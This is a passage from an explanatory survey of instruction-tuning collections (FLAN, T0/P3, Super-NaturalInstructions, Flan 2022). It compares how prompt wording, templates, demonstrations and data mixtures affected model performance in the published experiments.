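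The interquartile range can't support that conclusion. GPT-3's scores were close together because it did little better than guessing under nearly every wording. T0's advantage on RTE is its median of 81.23, which means it could do the task under most wordings. GPT-3 may have been sensitive to wording, since its best score came from the published prompt. But that prompt's lead of 6 points is weak evidence, because each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

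Removing the instructions affected T0's HellaSwag results more than any other change to the form of the prompt, an effect that its spread across templates does not show. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. With instructions, T0's median was 33.65 per cent, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions and had the model continue the passage, the median rose to 57.93, about the same as FLAN's score.

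Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are largely redundant when a task amounts to finishing a sentence. For T0 the instructions did harm here, since removing them raised the score by 24 points. Training on more prompts per dataset hadn't solved the problem, since the median with instructions stayed between 33 and 36 in all the tuned versions. The explanation based on sentence completion doesn't hold for every such task, however. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, which a model can also treat as sentence completion.

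### Why T0 and FLAN disagree

Adding templates had almost no effect on FLAN's average score. Webson and colleagues thought their own prompts might have helped because they varied more in length and creativity, but they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible, since another way of asking whether a premise entails a hypothesis probably adds less than a prompt written as an administrator's request to merge two posts. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same datasets, once with FLAN's templates and once with P3's.

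Another experiment shows that FLAN's result isn't universal. *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model* (2022) describes a method that trains soft prompts, which are learned vectors added to a model's input, and retrieves suitable ones for a new task. With this method, adding prompts per dataset improved accuracy more than adding datasets did. However, the method differs too much from ordinary instruction tuning to settle the disagreement.

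FLAN and T0 also differ in architecture. FLAN has only a decoder, which processes the input and output as one sequence, while T0 also has an encoder. Webson and colleagues suggested this difference to explain why tuning harmed FLAN at 8 billion parameters but helped T0 at 3 billion. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) supports their explanation, since encoder-decoder models pretrained with masked language modelling did best on new tasks after tuning on T0's training data. However, this doesn't explain why additional wordings would help one architecture and not the other. The Llama and Qwen models that Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned are decoder-only, like FLAN, and the small ones clearly benefited from more templates.

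Model size fits the evidence somewhat better. When Sadrieh and Štefánik replaced one template per dataset with a shuffled mixture of all of them, the average score rose by 5.2 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one. FLAN, a far larger model, may have had even less to gain. But the pattern isn't consistent, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 3.4 points, nearly as much as the smallest Qwen model.

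Neither the choice of statistic nor the total number of wordings explains the disagreement. FLAN's developers reported averages and T0's developers emphasised medians, but T0's mean accuracy over the 11 datasets also rose, from 55.9 with one prompt per dataset to 58.5 with an average of 5.7. T0's single-prompt version was already trained on 39 wordings, more than the 28 or fewer used for the FLAN version with four datasets per cluster and one template per dataset.

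The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Without CommitmentBank, going from one prompt to 5.7 raised T0's average median by only 1.6 points, close to the "negligible" effect in FLAN. Most likely, additional wordings have a modest benefit that tends to shrink in larger models. More varied prompts may increase it, but neither team's experiments can show by how much.

### Who wrote the test prompts

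As with FLAN, most of T0's test prompts came from the same pool of writers as its training prompts. Many of the entailment prompts came from earlier papers, but not all of those papers were independent of the T0 project. Nine of the 15 CommitmentBank prompts came from a paper by Albert Webson, who helped lead the project, and Ellie Pavlick.

Entailment was a held-out task for T0, but at least one of its test wordings also occurred in training. One prompt for RTE, an entailment dataset, gives the premise, the word "Question:", the hypothesis, and "True or False?" Contributors also used this format for PAWS, a paraphrase dataset in T0's training data.

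T0's developers ran one test with prompts from outside the pool, using 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark whose maintainers had written the prompts. T0 scored higher than the untuned model on all 14, averaging 46.6 against 36.0, although the gain was under 2 points on four tasks. T0 could therefore benefit from its training when other people wrote the prompts. Each task had only one prompt, so the test does not measure how much scores vary with wording.

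*Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022) tested the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 with prompts borrowed from other tasks. On RTE, prompts adapted from a set of mathematics problems had a median accuracy of 73.29 per cent, compared with 61.37 per cent for RTE's own prompts. Across eight datasets, prompts not used in training had a median rank of 42 out of 95, better than the 50.25 for prompts used in training.

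Orlanski was not comparing familiar and unfamiliar wordings of the same task, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding of Sun and colleagues that unfamiliar instructions lower performance. The training prompts included some for film and restaurant reviews, which may be a poor fit for entailment. Many of the rankings also rest on tiny differences. On WiC, the median scores he lists for prompts from different tasks are all between 50 and 52 per cent, and guessing gives 50.

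## Super-NaturalInstructions: one long definition for each task

FLAN and P3 supply many short wordings for each dataset, whereas Super-NaturalInstructions has one long wording for each task. *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced the 1,616 tasks, which span 76 types and 55 languages. Each task's instruction is a task definition, a plain-language description meant to be complete enough for an average reader to do the task.

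### Instructions first written for people

Super-NaturalInstructions grew out of a smaller collection called Natural Instructions, which had 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, built the smaller collection from the detailed instructions that researchers give crowdworkers when creating a dataset. They obtained these instructions from the makers of nine datasets and split them into steps, each of which became a task. One question-answering dataset, QASC, yielded tasks such as combining two facts and writing an incorrect answer.

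FLAN and P3 started with finished examples and added wording to ask for the answers. Crowdsourcing instructions exist before the examples do, so they have to specify what counts as a correct answer. In one P3 prompt for DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, a user "trying to figure out the answer" asks for help. The Natural Instructions version allows a phrase, a number or a date, limits phrases to five words and sets a format for dates. People who followed the instructions on 240 items from 12 tasks were right more than 96 per cent of the time.

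Mishra and colleagues tuned BART-base, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. Its ROUGE-L score was 13 without instructions and 32 with them. The definition mattered most for classification, where adding it to a one-sentence prompt raised the score from 7 to 50. For writing questions, solved examples raised the score from 27 to 53, while the definition raised it only to 35. This may be because examples can show what a typical question looks like more easily than they can show where the border between two classes lies.

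Natural Instructions has separate fields for the definition, things to avoid and points to emphasise. Super-NaturalInstructions merges them into one definition, giving up some detail in order to study scale, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the data. Eighty-eight contributors, including students doing a course project, took tasks from public datasets and from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing. They also invented some, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions.

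### One entry

Every entry contains a definition, positive examples with correct outputs, negative examples with wrong outputs, and the items to solve. The examples include short explanations. This is a condensed version of the entry for RTE, an entailment dataset also used to test FLAN and T0.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Decide whether the first sentence clearly entails the second, meaning that a reader of the first could conclude the second. Answer "1" if so and "0" otherwise. |
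| Positive example | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." Output: 0. The explanation points out that the sentences contradict each other. |
| Negative example | An oil company found damage at its 250,000-barrel-per-day refinery. / The company produces 250,000 barrels per day. Output: 0. According to the explanation, the output should have been 1. |
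| Item to solve | The Haitian leader Aristide "killed a conference" called by his prime minister. / Aristide had the prime minister murdered. Correct output: 0 |

The full definition is 46 words long. FLAN's "Can we infer the following?" is only five and doesn't explain what "infer" means, although the list of permitted answers helps. In the Super-NaturalInstructions task, the answers are digits, which a model can't guess from the two sentences and has to get from the definition or the examples.

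Wang and colleagues built each prompt by putting the definition after the word "Definition:" and each example under a numbered heading. The line "Now complete the following example" then introduces the new item. All 1,616 tasks use the same layout. They compared their collection with earlier ones as follows, though their count for P3 differs slightly from the one its creators gave.

| | FLAN | P3 | Natural Instructions | Super-NaturalInstructions |
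|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 62 | 176 | 61 | 1,616 |
| Instructions | 620 | 2,052 | 61 | 1,616 |
| Average length in words | 8.2 | 24.8 | 134.4 | 56.6 |

The variety in Super-NaturalInstructions is therefore between tasks, since each task has only one wording. Related tasks do have different definitions, with about 21 tasks for each type and 27 entailment tasks in the test set alone. But each definition comes with its own data, and sometimes its own answer labels. A model never has to give the same answer to the same item under two wordings, so the argument for using several templates doesn't apply here.

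### Tk-Instruct and the poor result for T0

Wang and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 English tasks and named the result Tk-Instruct. They tested it on 119 English tasks of 12 types. No test task shared a source dataset with a training task. Each prompt contained the task's definition and two positive examples as demonstrations. The models had to write their answers, unlike in T0's own tests.

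| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of a demonstration | none | 28.5 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human preferences. Tk-Instruct beat it by about 10 points with a sixteenth of the parameters. Crowdworkers also favoured Tk-Instruct, rating its answers at least as good as the reference answers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for InstructGPT. Tk-Instruct probably owes some of its lead to the fact that every prompt in its training used this exact layout.

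ROUGE-L can also overstate a model's ability. In grammar correction, returning the sentence unchanged scores 87, and Tk-Instruct scored 88. On 35 tasks in other languages, a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and InstructGPT 52.8, but simply copying the output of a demonstration scored 50.3.

T0 scored only 2 points higher than the untuned T5. On the entailment tasks it scored 33, while copying an answer from a demonstration would have scored 43. With P3's prompts, the same model's median accuracy on RTE was 81 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the style of T0's training prompts was too different from their own. That is plausible, since T0's training had included neither demonstrations nor definitions of this length. But T0 had also trained on far fewer tasks, and it now had to give answers such as "1" where the answer under its own prompts would often have been "yes".

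Later evidence supports the suspicion but doesn't rule out other explanations. *Self-Instruct* (2022) reports results for GPT-3 trained separately on about 50,000 examples each from T0's data and Super-NaturalInstructions. Tested on the 119 tasks with definitions alone, the model scored 37.9 after training on T0's data and 49.5 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers attributed the higher score to the similar style and formatting of the training and test instructions. The comparison controls for model size and amount of data, but the Super-NaturalInstructions training data still covered many more tasks.

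Models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions can also struggle with prompts in other formats. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a T5 model tuned on the dataset averaged 10.8 ROUGE-L on prompts from four other collections. The average rose to 44.6 when simple rules converted the same tasks to the Super-NaturalInstructions layout. Those rules also added demonstrations, so the 34-point gain is not due to layout alone. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the instructions as well, the average rose only to 46.6.

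### More tasks, but few examples of each

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on different numbers of tasks to see how many a model needs. The model scored 48.4 on the unseen tasks when trained on 128 tasks and 54.3 when trained on all 757. The score rose by a little over 2 points with each doubling and showed no sign of levelling off.

Adding examples of the same tasks helped far less. Scores rose up to about 64 examples per task, then levelled off at 53 to 55. On those figures, about 48,000 of the collection's 5 million examples do as well as the full training set. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their string-replacement experiments, which were more tightly controlled.

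Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large has about a quarter of the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model, but after training on all 757 tasks it scored 48.0, almost the same as the larger model trained on 128.

Each added task brings exactly one new definition, so these results can't show whether a model needs more tasks or more wordings. FLAN varied the two separately, which the published Super-NaturalInstructions dataset doesn't allow.

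### Changing the parts of the prompt

The fixed scheme does make another experiment easy. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on prompts made of different parts of each entry, then tested every version on every kind of prompt. These are the ROUGE-L scores for the most informative combinations:

| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with two demonstrations only | Tested with both |
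|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two demonstrations only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Short task label | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |

A model trained on definitions alone did poorly when given only demonstrations. Adding demonstrations to a definition raised its score only from 45.0 to 46.4, so it had apparently not learned to use them. The model trained on demonstrations alone did even worse when given only a definition, scoring 22.4, less than half the score of a model trained for that format. A model trained on short labels, which combine the name of a dataset with a type of task, used definitions better than the one trained on demonstrations.

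The model trained on both parts together had never seen a prompt with either part missing, but it came within 3 points of the specialist on definitions and within half a point of the specialist on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues called this robustness surprising, but the same model scored only 12.4 when a short task label was its only instruction.

The other parts of each entry contributed little. Adding two negative examples to both training and test prompts left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. In earlier work by Mishra and colleagues, BART scored slightly higher without negative examples (35 against 32), and GPT-3, which they did not tune, scored much higher (44 against 24).

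The table measures robustness to missing parts of the prompt. A prompt without its demonstrations is a mild case of a held-out style, because its structure is new to a model trained on full prompts. But each test task has the same definition, under the same heading, in every column that includes a definition. The good scores therefore show that the model could often use a definition it had never seen before, but not how well it would have done if that definition had been worded differently.

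With only one definition per task, the test can't show how much scores vary with wording, even when they are averaged over 119 tasks. If a model scores 30 on a task, the task may be hard, or the definition may happen to suit the model badly, and there is no second definition to help tell which. Researchers still use the test in this form. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which studies training on instructions that a model generates itself, reports results for the 119 tasks with definitions alone. To study wording or layout, later researchers had to write their own paraphrases of the definitions or alter the punctuation of the prompts.

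### Adding alternative definitions

In *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022) took 426 tasks from an early version of the collection and had computer science graduate students write as many alternative definitions as they could without changing the meaning. The students produced an average of 4.59 variants per task. The researchers then trained two small models, BART-base and T5-base, and compared training with the original definition alone to training with the variants.

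The students could use automatic rewriting tools, and the quality of the variants suffered. One original definition begins "Write a correct answer to the given question", and a variant of it begins "Handwriting a rectify reply to the given issue". The original also allows the answer to be a word, a phrase or a sentence, and the variants change "sentence" to "penalties", "punishments" and "condemnation". Other tasks have natural paraphrases.

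Puri and colleagues expressed the benefit as an exchange rate between instructions and examples. They trained a model with variants on 5 per cent of the examples and noted its score. They then estimated how many examples a model with one definition would need to match it, and divided the difference by the number of variants. For instance, if a model with six variants and 300 examples equals a model with one definition and 1,500 examples, each variant is worth (1,500 − 300) / 6 = 200 examples. These were their results for BART-base:

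| Share of examples used with variants | Trained and tested on one task | Trained and tested on eight tasks | Tested on tasks not used in training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 456 | 94 | 152 | 234 |
| 10 per cent | 460 | 58 | 280 | 266 |

"How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?" concludes that an additional instruction is worth about 200 examples on average. The number varies eightfold between settings, so the average poorly predicts any particular case.

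A more basic problem is that the gain from variants may have little to do with wording. With 5 per cent of the data, T5-base averaged 0.98 in ROUGE-L on three single tasks when it had one definition, and 75.72 when it had variants. A score below 1 suggests that the first model had barely begun to learn. Puri and colleagues state that they used equal numbers of examples, but this seems to mean equal numbers for each instruction. A model with eight variants would then train on several times as many prompts as a model with one definition.

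Their own follow-up supports the same conclusion. They cut the examples in proportion to the number of variants, which should make the total number of prompts about equal. The model with one definition then did better in nine of ten comparisons, averaging 48.8 against 42.2 on single tasks and 48.3 against 43.7 on eight tasks together. Puri and colleagues describe the model with variants as competitive, which is fair, since it had only a fraction of the distinct examples. But the result doesn't suggest that new wordings help more than new examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik, who did control for extra training, provide better evidence for using several templates.

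The variants also appeared to make models more robust to changes in the prompt. Puri and colleagues removed the definition, changed the order of the positive and negative examples, or removed all the examples. The scores are averages for T5-base over three tasks, with a separate model trained and tested on each.

| Training | Full prompt | No definition | Examples reordered | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
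| One definition, 10 per cent of data | 50.9 | 20.8 | 50.5 | 40.3 |
| Variants, 10 per cent of data | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| One definition, all data | 79.4 | 73.5 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Variants, all data | 83.2 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 |

The model with variants lost almost no performance in any condition, including the one with no definition, so it was probably not using the definitions. A model trained on a single task can recognise the task from the input, and definitions as garbled as some of these would make it rely on them even less. Such a model will be insensitive both to paraphrase and to changes in what the user wants.

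Puri and colleagues tested rewording more directly with the eight-task models, by replacing the original definitions with variants at test time. The T5-base model trained on one definition per task fell from 64.99 to 59.35, even with all the training data. The model trained on variants scored 67.15 on the originals and 67.38 on the variants. So training on one definition left the model partly dependent on its wording. The scores of the model trained on variants are less informative, because the paper does not describe the test variants as different from the training ones, and the model may have seen them in training.

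Definitions of tasks absent from training should avoid that problem. On these tasks, replacing the original definitions with variants lowered the score of the T5-base model trained with one definition per task by 1.7 points, and did not lower the score of the model trained with variants. But the scores in this setting are hard to believe. BART-base trained with variants scored 90.0 on the eight test tasks after training on other tasks, but 65.1 after training on those eight. Training on the test tasks should not lower the score by 25 points unless the two set-ups differed in some other way.

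## The Flan 2022 Collection: varied prompt formats as well as wordings

The wordings vary within each of the earlier collections, but each has a recognisable layout. The Flan 2022 Collection combines their tasks in one dataset and varies the layout too. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google first used it in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) to tune T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models with up to 540 billion, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. Longpre and colleagues then released the collection and tested which parts of the method mattered.

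The collection merges FLAN 2021, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with smaller sets of dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks. Longpre and colleagues count 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, while *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) counts 1,840 and 17.6 million. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 1,556 of the tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, but they gave that source only about 25 per cent of the weight in training, compared with 28 per cent for P3 and 46 per cent for FLAN 2021 together with the dialogue and programming tasks.

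### What the templates vary

The new templates vary several things besides the wording of the request:

- whether the instruction comes before or after the demonstrations
- the spacing and separators between the parts of a prompt
- whether the prompt lists the permitted answers, and how it formats them
- the number of demonstrations, which can be zero, two, three or five
- whether the model has to give only an answer or also its reasoning

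A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out the steps that lead to its answer. This helps with problems such as arithmetic because the model can use each intermediate result in the next step. In training, the correct output for such a prompt contains an explanation as well as the answer.

The table shows the entailment example about children playing football in four formats.

| Format | Prompt | Correct output |
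|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with options | Based on the premise "Three children are playing football in the park.", can we conclude that "Some children are outdoors."? OPTIONS: - yes - it is not possible to tell - no | yes |
| Zero-shot, without options | Sentence A: Three children are playing football in the park. Sentence B: Some children are outdoors. If sentence A is true, how about sentence B? | yes |
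| Few-shot | Q: If "A man is asleep.", can we say that "The man is running."? A: no ++++ input question: A woman is reading. If this premise is true, does that tell us: "The woman is reading a novel."? output answer: it is not possible to tell ++++ Sentence A: Three children are playing football in the park. Sentence B: Some children are outdoors. If sentence A is true, how about sentence B? Answer: | yes |
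| Chain of thought | Answer the following question by reasoning step by step. If "Three children are playing football in the park.", can we say that "Some children are outdoors."? | The children are in a park, and a park is outdoors. The answer is yes. |

Most of these wordings are adapted from samples of the collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The instruction to reason step by step is from *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar collection made at Meta.

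The few-shot row reproduces an unusual feature of the real data. One prompt for MNLI, an entailment dataset, has five demonstrations in five different wordings. One answer follows "A:", another follows "output answer:", and a third follows a string of asterisks and the word "Answer:". To use these demonstrations, a model has to treat all five wordings as the same task. Other prompts in the sample repeat one wording throughout, as FLAN's original few-shot prompts did.

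OpenOrca's *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, a public copy of the 2022 data, has versions of both the FLAN and P3 tasks with and without answer options. FLAN 2021, by contrast, always listed the options in classification prompts.

The tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions vary less than this suggests. In samples of those tasks, each definition keeps its original wording, and only the text around it changes. The same definition may follow the heading "Definition:" or "Detailed Instructions:", or be presented as a problem a teacher sets a student. So for about 85 per cent of the tasks in the collection, the new templates give a model practice at finding a definition in different surrounding text, but not at following a reworded one.

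Longpre and colleagues also wrote more inverted tasks for the dialogue, programming and reasoning data, since the three older collections already contained some. A model might have to reconstruct a conversation from its latest turn, or write the programming problem that a piece of code solves. For reasoning tasks, the team used every arrangement of question, answer and explanation. One sample prompt gives an entailment question and its answer, followed by "What step-by-step reasoning justifies that answer?" There are three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

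### Leaving out one ingredient at a time

To measure what each ingredient contributed, Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the full collection and on versions with one ingredient missing. They tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 tasks from BIG-bench on which PaLM had scored below the average human rater.

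| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Without input inversion | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

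The model trained without few-shot templates scored 47.3 on MMLU when it got only the question, and 38.7 when it also got solved examples, which should have made the task easier. Prompts with solved examples were a held-out format for this model, and the drop shows how much an unfamiliar format can matter even when it adds useful information. Training on few-shot prompts eliminated the drop.

Leaving out input inversion lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points, more than any other omission. It lowered the few-shot score by 11.2 points, second only to leaving out few-shot templates. On eight tasks that were in the training data, the zero-shot score was almost unchanged at 73.8. This fits the view that inverted tasks help by giving a model more kinds of task to learn from, which prepares it better for new ones.

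The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. Longpre and colleagues say the inverted tasks they added came only from the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data. Yet removing all the chain-of-thought data lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by only 2.8 points. In a separate experiment with all sources weighted equally, removing the dialogue data lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points, and removing the programming data by 0.5. It would be strange if the inverted versions of these tasks affected the score several times as much as the whole datasets. The ablation may also have removed inverted tasks that came with the older collections, or changed the balance of the training data in some other way.

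Balancing the sources improved every score. Longpre and colleagues chose the proportions by removing one source at a time from an equal mixture, then using their judgement. Renduchintala and colleagues later tried a more systematic method, representing each task by the average embedding of its prompts (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) and repeatedly picking the task that added most to what the chosen tasks already covered. On three models with 7 billion parameters, this did better than sampling tasks equally or in proportion to their size. With a limited number of training examples, performance peaked after the first few representative tasks and declined as they added more, which suggests that many of the collection's tasks duplicate one another.

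### Mixing prompts with and without demonstrations

Longpre and colleagues found that training on few-shot prompts improved zero-shot performance, and vice versa. They had expected a trade-off between the two, especially in a model as small as 3 billion parameters. Zero-shot performance rose markedly when as few as 5 per cent of the training prompts were few-shot, and adding 10 per cent or more of zero-shot prompts to few-shot training improved few-shot performance. The best scores came from mixtures with between 10 and 90 per cent few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion mattered much less than including both kinds.

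The argument for varied wordings may also apply to formats, since a model trained on a single format can learn to rely on features such as the position of the question. For formats, though, variety clearly raised scores in an experiment.

Mixed training did not improve every result. Removing the few-shot templates slightly raised the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard and raised the average on five reasoning datasets with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts from 35.8 to 38.9. Longpre and colleagues originally reported that mixed training gave stronger performance in all settings. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they changed this to "equivalent or stronger", which still doesn't fit the reasoning result.

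Iyer and colleagues at Meta got a worse result from mixing prompts with and without demonstrations. They tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a decoder-only model, with one to five demonstrations in some of the training prompts. With demonstrations in 7.5 per cent of the prompts, the average score on their validation tasks fell from 44.7 to 43.9 when the model was tested without demonstrations, and from 56.0 to 51.6 when it was tested with five. With demonstrations in about a third of the prompts, the scores were 43.8 and 53.8. The tuned models often did not follow the required answer format, and gave short answers even when the demonstrations contained reasoning.

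The separators seem to explain much of this. Iyer and colleagues varied the marker before the answer, choosing at random from a small set to prevent overfitting, but they always separated demonstrations with the same three line breaks. When they used different separators at test time, the problems became much less severe, which suggests that the model had learned to associate three line breaks with a certain kind of output. Flan 2022 varies its separators, so a model tuned on it is less likely to learn such an association.

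The choice of test also explains part of the disagreement. Iyer and colleagues found that training with demonstrations hurt performance only on tasks in which the model had to write its answer. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmarks that Longpre and colleagues used, Iyer and colleagues also found that it improved scores, by 2 to 3 per cent. They left demonstrations out of the training of their final models because of the harm to tasks with written answers.

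### Different collections, same base model

Comparisons between published models such as FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct do not separate the effects of the training data from those of the pretrained model. Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection.

| Training collection | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
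|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| FLAN 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Flan 2022 gave the best result on three of the four measures, with the largest leads when the prompts contained demonstrations. The exception is zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, where the model tuned on FLAN 2021 scored 1.9 points higher. The Flan 2022 model trained without few-shot templates also beat the full version there, so mixing formats may slightly lower scores on these tasks. When prompts without demonstrations asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, the full Flan 2022 model scored 33.9 and the FLAN 2021 model scored 26.0.

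Super-NaturalInstructions did worst on every measure, although it has far more tasks than FLAN 2021 or P3. In the experiment with equally weighted sources, removing it took away most of the tasks but lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the P3 tasks that were not in FLAN 2021 lowered the score to 44.7. However, when Longpre and colleagues drew tasks at random from the whole collection, MMLU scores kept rising as they added tasks, up to the full number, for all but the smallest model. More tasks help, but seem to help less when they all come from one source.

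Iyer and colleagues suggest that the "very specific input-output format" of Super-NaturalInstructions may be responsible. They give an example from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, in which a terrorist sets off a bomb and the model has to choose the likelier result. The FLAN prompt gives the question "What is the effect?" and two options, and requires the text of the right one. The Super-NaturalInstructions prompt describes the task at length, explains how the alternatives are numbered in the input, and requires the answer "1" or "2". A model trained on prompts in this format may do badly on prompts that lack it.

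Their remark came from an experiment with different data mixtures. When they cut the share of Super-NaturalInstructions from 71 to 25 per cent in favour of other collections, zero-shot performance on Super-NaturalInstructions' held-out task types rose slightly, from 52.4 to 54.5, but performance on new tasks of familiar types fell from 69.3 to 63.0. Additional training in this format therefore helped with tasks close to the training data but not with more distant ones.

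Tk-Instruct's results show how closely a model can become tied to one format. Its training prompts always had two demonstrations, and Iyer and colleagues tested it with other numbers. These are average ROUGE-L scores on three types of held-out task from Super-NaturalInstructions:

| Model | No demonstrations | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 46.1 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
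| OPT-IML, 175 billion parameters | 51.5 | 53.6 | 53.0 |

Tk-Instruct lost almost 7 points when the number of demonstrations rose from two to five. OPT-IML, tuned on eight collections with different formats, scored about the same with two as with five, but lower than Tk-Instruct in both cases. It hardly benefited from demonstrations, so its stable scores could mean that it copes with different formats or that it makes little use of demonstrations.

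### No separate test of template variety

The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML tuned on all of Meta's data, scoring 50.3 zero-shot and 52.4 few-shot, compared with 49.1 and 47.1. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94 per cent of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022, so the choice of tasks can't explain much of the difference. They think the templates and the mixture of formats may be the main reasons.

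Iyer and colleagues point to other differences between the models. T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and OPT on 180 billion, and their architectures differ. Separating these explanations would require tuning the same model on both collections, which Longpre and colleagues could not do because Meta had not released OPT-IML's templates and mixture.

How much instruction tuning helps depends on the pretrained model. When prompts included demonstrations, tuning on Flan 2022 raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's MMLU score from 25.9, about the level of guessing, to 54.9. The same method raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score only from 71.3 to 73.5. Much of T5's improvement may come from learning to answer prompts at all, since its original pretraining consisted mainly of restoring missing text.

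Longpre and colleagues attribute repeated improvements during development to their more varied templates, but acknowledge that they "do not have dedicated experiments" comparing the versions. Their ablations remove whole formats, types of data or inverted tasks, but none reduces the number of wordings while keeping the tasks and formats the same. The evidence therefore can't establish whether additional wordings help, a question on which the FLAN and T0 experiments had conflicting results.

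They also report only average performance, not the spread across wordings. The higher averages are good evidence that Flan 2022 produces more capable models than the older collections, but not that those models are less sensitive to wording. Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing a single word could still lower Flan-T5-large's performance.

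## Tuned models tested on newly written instructions

Sun and colleagues tested each tuned model on the same tasks with two sets of instructions. The first came from the model's own training data, and 36 graduate students in natural language processing wrote the second for the experiment.

The students were volunteers with some experience of such models. Sun and colleagues asked them to write the instruction they thought would work best for each task, so the new wordings were not meant to trip the models up. The main comparison used 160 of the 319 instructions: 20 general ones for MMLU and ten for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small subset of BIG-bench. There were 103 seen wordings for Flan 2022, 51 for Alpaca and 28 for P3.

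The test covered five models: two Flan-T5 models; T0++, a version of T0 tuned on 55 datasets; and two Alpaca models, which are LLaMA models tuned on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Each model's answer was the permitted choice to which it assigned the highest probability, so badly formatted answers could not lower the scores. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across wordings after the ± sign, and then the drop in points for each group of tasks. A minus sign means accuracy was higher with the new wordings.

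| Model | Seen wordings | New wordings | Overall drop | MMLU | Question answering | Two-class tasks | Multi-class tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 ± 1.7 | 54.2 ± 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 ± 2.3 | 49.8 ± 2.8 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 38.5 ± 4.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 |
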